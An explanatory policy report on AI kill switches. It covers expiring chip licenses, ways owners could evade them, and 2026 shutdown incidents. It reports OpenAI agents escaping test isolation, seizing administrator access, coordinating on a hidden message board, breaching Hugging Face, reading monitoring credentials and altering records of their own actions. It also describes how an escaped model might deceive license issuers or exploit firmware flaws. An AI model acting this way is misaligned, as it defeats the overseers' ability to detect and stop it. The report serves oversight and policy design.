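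Researchers call any function built into an AI chip that can report on, limit or halt its use a hardware-enabled mechanism. Offline licensing is the closest to a kill switch. The chip works only while it has a valid license, which eventually expires, and it can check the license without a live connection. Two 2024 reports proposed the idea, one by Kulp and colleagues for RAND and the other by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

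### How an expiring license works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, turns the idea into a procedure for existing chips. It depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The regulator signs licenses with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one, so taking the chip apart reveals nothing that would help someone forge a license. The procedure has five steps:

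1. The chip starts and checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware, the low-level software that operates it.
2. The firmware looks for a license, a small file that names one chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work).
3. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity, and that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before.
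4. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the license twice, and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and refuses to compute until it gets another license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An AI chip running at a typical speed of 1.7 billion cycles per second would use them up in just under seven days. An owner could request licenses by email and load them by hand, so the scheme would also work on an isolated network.

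The RAND paper proposed a milder penalty for an expired license. According to Ansari, the chip would drop to 1 percent of its performance, so a day's work would take more than three months. The paper compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already present in a processor.

### Why an off signal is weaker

An owner could defeat a remote off switch by unplugging the chip's network cable. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) rejects remote switches because nobody can reliably send a signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

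Under a licensing scheme, an owner who unplugged the network cable would only block the chip's next license renewal, and the chip would stop when its current license expired. The scheme therefore fails closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does.

An off signal does have the advantage of speed, since it could stop a connected chip within seconds, while a licensed chip runs until its allowance is gone. A regulator could use both methods.

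### Where to put the check

The quickest option is to change the firmware. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 already has the necessary security features, and estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. In the best case, chips already sold could receive the update within a year.

Nvidia set a precedent in 2021 by restricting cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler than restricting mining, because the chip doesn't have to recognize what kind of work it is doing. But within weeks of launching the first restricted card, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Petrie points out that a single flawed firmware release, once signed, could let owners evade licensing indefinitely on any chip they never updated again.

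*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious system, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It could stop the chip from running without a license and enforce rules that regulators wrote years later, such as a limit on the size of a training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding hardware to existing chips or changing only their firmware.

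Ansari reports that the designers are confident some version is feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to be less secure and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has yet measured how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check across the whole chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each perform a simple function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a license signed for that number, so old licenses can't be reused. When a block's licensed allowance runs out, it stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

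Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of hardware, and that it would take four more years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the hardware would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

In the most concrete test of 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), researchers simulated slowing down an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip from 2020. They restricted parts of its memory system while it ran the main calculations in a language model. Cutting one resource to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80 percent. Most of the scientific and graphics programs they tried slowed much less, and the throttle needed very little extra circuitry.

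Ma and Forzani consider a complete shutdown too blunt because it also stops harmless work on the chip and creates a single point of failure. Throttling would give people time to investigate an attack but would not end it, since a model slowed by 80 percent would still do in five hours what it used to do in one. Throttling would also need a trigger, which makes it a stop command unless designers tie it to an expiring license.

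### A cluster on 30-day licenses

Suppose a company trains models on 100,000 H100s with 30-day licenses. To be safe, it renews each license when 15 days are left, which resets it to 30 days. If the regulator stopped granting renewals, every chip would have between 15 and 30 days left. If the company had just renewed them all, the whole cluster would run for another 30 days.

A cluster of this size needs about that long for a training run at SB 1047's threshold, so the company might start and finish one after the regulator had cut it off.

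A shorter license would stop the cluster sooner after a refused renewal, but would make it more vulnerable to faults. The chip can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection, so the time left on the license keeps it running in either case. The table assumes that the company always renews halfway through the license term.

| License term | Running time after a refusal | Outage it can always survive | Renewals per chip per year |
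|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 to 30 days | 15 days | 24 |
| 7 days | 3.5 to 7 days | 3.5 days | 104 |
| 1 day | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours | 730 |
| 1 hour | 30 to 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 17,520 |
| 1 minute | 30 to 60 seconds | 30 seconds | About 1 million |

A licensing service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours came in a single outage, a cluster on daily licenses would keep running, but one on hourly licenses would stop for about eight hours, wasting about $2 million of computing at $2.50 per chip per hour. Under Mark Nitzberg's proposal for one-minute licenses, an interruption of a little over 30 seconds could stop the whole cluster.

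Daily or weekly licenses look like a reasonable compromise for training, because a run lasts weeks and stopping it a few days late may be tolerable. They would be far too slow to stop an AI agent in the middle of a cyberattack.

Chips with longer licenses still depend partly on the service. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its current allowance when it is switched off, so it may need a new license after every repair or power cut. Under the 2025 design, this rule also helps protect against theft, because a chip that is unplugged and stolen won't work when it is plugged back in.

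The calculation leaves out the possibility that the owner might stockpile licenses. One spare per chip would extend the 30 days to 60. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used up its previous license before they issue another.

The other way is to use the chips in turn. In the 2025 design, the allowance falls with each operation, so an idle chip keeps its allowance while it has power. An owner who could no longer renew it could run one copy of a model on eight chips, enough to hold a compressed trillion-weight model, and switch to another eight when those ran out. With 12,500 groups of eight and at least 15 days of allowance left in each, the copy could in theory run for more than 500 years. A counter that fell whenever the chip had power, even when idle, would prevent this.

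### An owner with tools and time

The chip's owner can also try to break the mechanism. In the firmware design, an attacker might tamper with the wires that carry the usage count or disable the function that halts the chip. Petrie concedes this version is open to physical attack. Its main protection is that such attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

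Security blocks would make tampering much harder. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the adjacent working circuits, and the features on the most advanced chips are too small for most common circuit-editing tools. In the flexible-guarantee designs, the enclosure would detect an intrusion and wipe its secrets or blow microscopic fuses. A *flex HEGs memo* (2024) on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio requires that bypassing the check leave the device permanently inoperable, a principle similar to that of a nuclear weapon's weak link.

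Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found ways into Intel's SGX, an earlier attempt to seal off part of a processor from its owner. Ansari thinks absolute protection is the wrong standard and would settle for ensuring that tampering leaves evidence, as in international nuclear inspections. That would work with a company or country that admits inspectors, but it wouldn't help against a criminal group with a stolen server.

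Both of Petrie's designs focus on attacks that work on thousands of chips, and the 2025 paper mainly aims to prevent attacks on 10,000 or more. That focus makes sense for preventing unauthorized training, but someone who has stolen a finished model needs only eight chips to run it. A skilled laboratory might well manage to modify eight chips under the firmware design. If each chip had 10,000 security blocks, the same laboratory would have to defeat more than 40,000 of them.

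A model that had escaped its developer couldn't cut into a chip without human help. It would more likely look for a flaw in the firmware or deceive the people who issue licenses.

### Chips that never check

A law requiring chips to have a shutdown circuit can't add one to chips already sold. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), existing data-center chips will stay in use through a substantial transition period, but their share of computing power should decline as newer chips spread.

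Older chips that work without a license could quickly become a small share of all computing power. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip required a license, the older chips' share of that total would fall to one-eighth after 30 months and to about 4 percent after four years. Training a frontier model on the older chips alone would become increasingly difficult, but running one would not, because it takes only eight chips and millions of the older ones would still exist.

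A firmware update could bring older chips into the scheme, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests requiring the update for warranty coverage or for easier approval of future purchases. A cloud company that buys new chips every year would probably agree, but a smuggler would keep the old firmware.

### One key for every chip

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licenses. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public key is part of the chip's wiring, so the regulator could not replace it after a theft. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips. The regulator could also split the signing power so that each license needed approval from, say, two of three organizations.

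Splitting the key would also divide the authority to shut chips down. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes governing AI agents through signed licenses, locates that authority in the signing key. The chip can count operations, but people have to judge whether an agent has done harm.

Ansari's *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a pause button that governments or international bodies could use. Ansari expects many countries to reject any scheme that lets a foreign power disable their chips. Requiring several governments to agree might reassure them, but Ansari calls shared control of training runs "speculative" and notes that nobody has settled what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

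The opposite danger is that a fault could stop every chip at once. If an attacker or an accident destroyed all copies of the private key, nobody could sign another license, and chips with hardwired public keys would be permanently useless once their allowances ran out. A flaw in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work. Petrie mostly proposes standard precautions, including backup keys in several places, licenses that last for days, and a plan to deliver them by satellite or on physical storage if the network fails. These would make a mass failure less likely, but a failure at the licensing authority could still stop every chip that depended on it.

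The RAND fallback to 1 percent of normal speed would not help much here. It might keep a few essential functions running, but the service would be unusable for most customers.

### Nvidia and the H20

Nvidia makes most of the chips that a licensing law would affect, and it has publicly rejected kill switches. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He noted that the chips run in hospital CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

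The post followed accusations from China about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese data centers to comply with American export controls. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that after Washington lifted its restrictions on the chip, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether it had a backdoor. The regulator also demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the accusation, and Reber cited as a warning the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a backdoor for the American government.

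Nvidia's argument applies only partly to licensing. In its post, the company objects to controls that disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, but a buyer would know about an expiring license from the start. Its objection to "single-point" controls is harder to answer, because one stolen or lost key could affect a huge number of chips. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. Beijing summoned the company over a mere suspicion of a kill switch, so foreign customers might well avoid chips that openly needed an American agency's permission to run.

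### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China and would not require a chip to stop working. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, points out that the bill's text rules out reading it as a requirement for kill switches.

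The bill may not require a change to the chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable methods, including on-site audits and certifications by American companies that they still control their chips. Another method is a "ping", in which a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and the chip answers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a software system of this kind would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

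The chip industry seems to say different things about the bill in public and in private. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former chip designer who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

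On November 30, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the inventory and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one cluster at SB 1047's threshold would contain.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. A House committee had approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, and the Senate had included the bill in its annual defense package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the final package. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

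In 2025 Foster planned a bill that would also prevent chips from starting up without a proper export license, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he will propose licenses for operating advanced processors in 2027, with each chip verifying its license before it connects. If chips checked only then, one already running could continue until its next restart. To stop it sooner, the law would have to require licenses that expire during use.

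## Will the switch be used in time, and what does a wrong stop cost?

Even a chip with an expiring license keeps working until somebody refuses to renew the license, and OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a job only after a person or a monitoring program orders a stop. AI companies and the US government had to make several such decisions in 2026. In the best-documented case, OpenAI missed or misread warnings for weeks, then took hours to begin stopping the agents.

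### Alarms on three weekends

In May 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), some had used the same server to reach the internet by May 26. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time, but nobody stopped the runs.

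On Saturday, June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The agents had gained administrator access to a server the day before. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The agents kept working until their traffic crashed the server late on July 4.

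The crash prompted a second investigation on Sunday, July 5. Responders found accounts the agents had created, then took the server offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders in charge were still unaware of the message board, although responders had seen it in June. Evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

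OpenAI's next alert came on Sunday, July 19, when agents were attacking its own research systems again. Hugging Face had already cut off the intruders on July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over.

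All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend, and the break-in at Hugging Face also began on a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Its weekend response may have been slower before.

### From start to stop

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, found that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed its cases on July 30 and dated the earliest to April. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

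| Incident | Start | Detection | Decision | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | June 26 | June 27 | Staff let the evaluation continue | Server taken offline July 5, after it crashed |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Internet access July 8; break-in July 11 | July 19 | July 19–20 | Evaluation blocked July 20; last version of the model shut down July 29 |
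| Anthropic models breach outside systems during tests | April | By July 30 | Halt outside cybersecurity evaluations | By August 31 |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | By September 25 | Pause tool-using work on the most capable models | By September 25 |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | September 20 | An alert during the run | Stop the run | About two and a half hours after the alert |

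The second row contains two long delays. Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to act. After making the connection with Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine more days to find and stop every version of the main model responsible. It reported on July 23 that all work with that family of models had ended, and on July 25 it stopped all training and inference of the model and its derivatives. On July 29 it found one more saved version that was still receiving a little traffic. Someone evidently wanted to stop every version on July 23 but did not have a complete list.

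No decision by OpenAI ended the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that the agents' activity peaked on July 11 and fell after many of their runs ended early the next day. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face then shut out the remaining agents. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the dates of detection and decision come only from OpenAI's own account.

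The agents organized much faster than the people did. The first post on the main message board went up on July 8, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Even if OpenAI had noticed the board that evening, a response that took days would have been too slow.

### Why people let a dangerous run continue

The June 27 decision looks worse now than it probably did at the time. Scanning a network is normal for a model taking a hacking test, so the alarm could easily have looked like a sign that the test was working as intended.

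False alarms make such judgments harder. METR reports that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor checked 20,000 of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 20 false alarms. At half an hour each, staff would need ten hours to clear them, and after dismissing so many false alarms, they may well dismiss a real one.

Agents can also interfere with the evidence. In this case they researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. The tool still raised the alarm on July 19, but a more careful attacker with the same credentials might try to keep operators from learning that a shutdown was needed.

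OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning as it works, but did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after the fact, when it knew what to look for, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

The August rule addresses that weakness by telling staff to pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, so a serious incident should lead to a pause within about an hour. The September training run continued for about two and a half hours after its alert. This was a great improvement on July, but it suggests that the rule did not work as quickly as intended.

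OpenAI is therefore building tools that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff on duty did not respond. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. Such shutdowns would remove the wait for a human decision, but some false alarms would then cause unnecessary stops.

### Stops that companies chose

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 and moved staff to security and safety work. The company described "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A broader pause followed in late September, and work resumed on October 1.

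Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Michael Vermeer of RAND doubted that companies would use a working switch, since stopping is expensive and helps their competitors. These pauses are evidence against the broadest version of his claim, because both companies accepted delays in a fast-moving market, apparently without an order from any official.

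These stops are weaker evidence of what a company would do about a product in use, because they all affected training, testing or an unreleased model, and no customer lost a service. Most also followed an incident that had already damaged the company's reputation. The shelved release is the best evidence of willingness to act early, since OpenAI held the model back because of its own tests. In each case the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

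### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government made the decision behind the only stop in 2026 that took a leading model away from the public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, after the Commerce Department's order about foreign nationals, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. To time the cutoff, the software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came shortly before 9:58 p.m., and at 9:59 he received an error message recommending an older model. The cutoff took 4 hours and 38 minutes, at least for his account. Anthropic's lawyers and managers presumably used part of that time, so the technical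 work may have taken much less.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence.

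Anthropic's later tests support its objection. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code. If those results are right, the order removed almost no capability from attackers, who could have used another model. However, Anthropic had the most to gain from these results, and the government may have considered information that Anthropic did not have.

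The suspension led Anthropic to train a new filter that, by the company's own measurements, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also rejects more harmless programming requests than before, so some of the disruption continued after the model came back.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. A few American organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. Anthropic was technically able to switch the models back on at any time, and spent those weeks reviewing evidence and negotiating with officials. When a shutdown is disputed, the restart may therefore depend far more on who must approve it than on engineering.

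### Promises to pause

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company would choose its own thresholds, and no outside body could penalize a company that ignored its own.

Anthropic had similarly promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version, effective February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

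That change weakens the promise in close races, where supporters of a mandate expect trouble. A company with a comfortable lead can wait, but one with close rivals has the most reason to cut corners and, under the new policy, no commitment to stop. Anthropic's reasoning is still understandable, because the public may be no safer if a careful company pauses alone and a less careful one overtakes it.

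Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its training even though it had dropped the promise. Its conduct suggests that outsiders can learn fairly little from a pledge about what a company will do in an emergency. A law could apply the same duty to every American competitor. But the AI Kill Switch Act would not replace the promise, because it does not cover training and does not require a company to use its switch until the secretary of homeland security orders it to.

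### Twenty million dollars a day

If a company refused such an order, the bill's heaviest penalty would be $20 million a day, a figure that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) also cites. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That comes to:

$65 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $178 million a day

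An 18-day refusal would cost the company at most $360 million in fines, about 11 percent of the roughly $3.2 billion it would take in over the same period.

But an order to stop one model would not end all of that revenue. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its other models stayed available, and some customers presumably moved to them. It is better to compare the fine with the revenue the company would lose by obeying. The two are equal for a model that brings in $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, if none of its customers switch to the company's other models.

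Stopping a model also saves the company the cost of running it. If half of the model's revenue went on computing, the break-even point would rise to $14.6 billion a year. The fine might therefore be a serious deterrent for a model in its first weeks but a weak one for an established flagship, which more people would depend on. A company would have other reasons to obey, including the threat of contempt of court and the reaction of its customers.

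### What a mistaken stop costs

Stopping Fable 5 caused fairly little disruption, because the model had been available for only three days and its predecessors kept running. Even so, ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a development project that stopped because older Claude models were much less accurate at the work. Shutting down a model that businesses had relied on for a year would stop many more projects in the same way.

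Gary Barlet of Illumio warned ITPro that workflows built on a model could be "disrupted overnight". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies face more risk, because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models and have less money to maintain alternatives. Both work for security vendors, and neither estimates the losses.

Outages give a rough idea of what happens when a shared service disappears. When OpenAI's login system failed on August 20, 2026, users could not sign in to ChatGPT or load earlier conversations. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI outage impacts logins, ChatGPT and APIs* (2026) reports that Australian complaints on the website Downdetector peaked at 877. That number mostly reflects how many people bothered to report a problem, so it is little help in estimating what the outage cost businesses that had built the model into their operations.

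A more serious warning comes from outside AI. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed procedures, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the disruption lasted for days because technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

A developer could restart a hosted model without visiting its customers' computers, so recovery from a mistaken stop might be easier. But a hospital that had used the model to sort incoming patients or draft records would still have a backlog, and might have too few staff who remembered the manual procedure. Hospitals that relied on the same model through different software companies would all lose it at once, without having known that they shared a supplier.

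A stop can also take tools away from people responding to an attack. When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the July intrusion with hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident. A government that shut down a popular hosted model during a cyberattack could leave many other defenders without a tool they need.

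### How the fear of a mistake delays a decision

The cost of a mistaken stop affects how much evidence people want before they act. In a simple model, stopping costs an amount C whether or not the danger is real. It prevents harm of size H if the danger is real, which has probability p. Stopping is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds the cost:

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose the possible harm is $100 million, the amount of economic damage that can count as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. If pausing an internal evaluation costs $50,000, the pause is justified when the probability of that harm is above 0.05 percent. If suspending a public model costs its customers and developer $50 million, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. Collecting enough evidence to establish such a high probability takes time, during which a real incident would get worse.

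The numbers are invented, but they help explain why, in 2026, companies readily paused training while the only suspension of a leading public model came from the government. The person deciding may also not face the same costs as everyone else. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would compare C with $10 million instead of $100 million. It would then want a probability of 0.5 percent before pausing the evaluation and would have no financial reason to suspend the public model.

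An official has nearly the opposite problem, because the department doesn't lose the revenue and the public may blame it for a disaster it could have prevented. It may therefore act on weak evidence, as Anthropic believes happened in June. A company's reluctance and an official's haste could justify giving each some say, as long as they aren't left arguing while the system runs.

Making a stop cheaper would help with both errors. If suspending the public model cost $5 million instead of $50 million, a 5 percent probability would be enough to justify it, and a mistaken stop would do a tenth of the damage. Customers could reduce the cost by arranging a substitute in advance, as Guccione and Barlet recommend. A developer could keep an older model ready to take over, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Fable 5.

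A narrower order would also do less harm than a complete shutdown, if the company could carry it out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

### Thresholds and drills

People can make part of the decision before an emergency. RAND's 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* treats detection, escalation and containment as separate tasks and calls for clear escalation thresholds. OpenAI's record shows why the separation is useful. In May the company detected a problem but did not escalate it, and in June the alarm reached people who could have recommended a stop but saw no need for one.

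A useful threshold would be an event that responders can observe quickly, such as an agent gaining administrator access or reaching the internet from an isolated test. "Loss of control" is too vague for someone on duty to apply. Under a rule based on administrator access, OpenAI would have had to keep the evaluations stopped after the July 5 findings until it understood how the agents had gained that access and what else they could reach. OpenAI now plans severity levels that determine who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

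Far fewer organizations practice shutdowns than plan for them. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals for a July 2026 report. ITPro reports that 79 percent of their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, while Kiteworks had forecast 60 percent. The survey covers companies that use agents, so it isn't direct evidence about frontier developers, but it suggests that many customers could not stop an agent on their own systems while they waited for the developer to act.

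A realistic drill would begin with an ambiguous alert at an inconvenient hour, without staff knowing whether it was real. The organizers would record how long people took to notice the alert, reach someone with authority, decide, and stop every copy. They could then restart the system and check which customers' services had failed. Some drills should start with a false alarm, because staff also need practice recognizing one and reversing a mistaken stop. British lawmakers' proposed data-center clause would require regular exercises of the shutdown itself, but most of OpenAI's delay in July came before anyone had ordered a shutdown.

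## How each mechanism compares with a strong link

A strong link prevents a detonation until someone authorizes it. Most AI kill switches have to interrupt a process that is already running, which explains most of the ways they fall short of a strong link.

A nuclear weapon is inert nearly all the time. Nobody loses anything while it is inert, so its designers could design it so that faults leave it inert. An AI model is useful only while it runs, and it does harm with the same chips and the same kind of output that make it useful. A barrier that blocked all of a model's output would be as safe as the one around a warhead, but nobody would pay for the model.

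An operator has to notice something before interrupting it. Weaver reports that in 2008 a maintenance crew at a Minuteman III missile silo found that a fire had destroyed cables leading to the missile five days earlier without anyone knowing. The fire left the warhead undamaged, but a strong link would have blocked stray current whether or not anyone had noticed the fire. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for eleven days in July before an alert led the company to act, and until then its ability to stop them had no effect.

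Nor can an interruption undo what the system did before the stop took effect.

### When permission becomes routine

Two of the mechanisms, software permission and expiring chip licenses, look more like a strong link because they stop the system when a message fails to arrive. But they need approval much more often than a strong link, which needs its signal only when a crew has decided to arm the weapon. OpenAI's Control Room approves requests all day for any job that nobody has stopped. If each chip had a one-day license that was renewed halfway through its term, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 73 million approvals a year.

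No person could review each of those approvals, so software would grant them by default. Withholding one would again depend on somebody noticing a problem. A permission to run therefore protects well against a broken connection or a crashed server, but works much like a stop command against a misbehaving model.

True prevention has to come before the work starts. A developer can refuse to begin a job without an approved safety case, or train a model on machines with no route to the internet. An isolated test environment is AI's closest equivalent to a weapon's exclusion region, and it has the same difficulty, because the agents inside need some supplies from outside. OpenAI's agents got out through the server that delivered their software. That server was the opening in the barrier, and it handled ordinary requests all day, whereas a strong link keeps the opening blocked until it receives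 one unlikely signal.

### Five mechanisms and four tests

The table applies the four tests to each mechanism as it stood in early December 2026. Chip licenses exist only as designs, so their row describes what they would do if they worked as intended.

| Mechanism | Is the safe state the default? | Physics or people? | Independent of the model? | Every path covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty on the developer | No. The model runs until somebody orders a stop | People, from the official who gives the order to the engineer who carries it out | Partly. Officials are independent but rely on the developer's staff and systems | No. Developers cannot stop published, stolen or escaped copies |
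| Software permission to run | Yes if the permission service fails; no if nobody spots the danger | Software refuses requests after a person or a monitor orders a stop | Partly. The check is outside the agent's own code but on the same company's infrastructure | No. Software without the check can run the model |
| Grid disconnection | No. Power flows until the utility cuts it, and then batteries take over | People give the order; physics stops the servers when backup power runs out | Yes. The utility's breaker is outside the developer's systems | No. Other sites keep running |
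| On-site power-off | Usually no. The servers keep running if the button's circuit fails | A person acts, and the loss of power stops the servers | Yes if a technician opens the breakers by hand; doubtful if software does it | No. It stops only the machines behind that breaker |
| Expiring chip licenses | Yes. The chip stops when its allowance runs out | Circuitry stops the chip, but people decide whether to renew | Mostly. The signing key is elsewhere, though a firmware flaw could bypass the check | No. Older and modified chips don't need a license |

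Expiring licenses do best in the table, but they are the only mechanism that nobody has built. Among those available today, a breaker between the batteries and the servers comes closest to relying on physics, because a chip without electricity can't compute, whatever its software does. But the breaker works only if someone notices the emergency and walks over to it.

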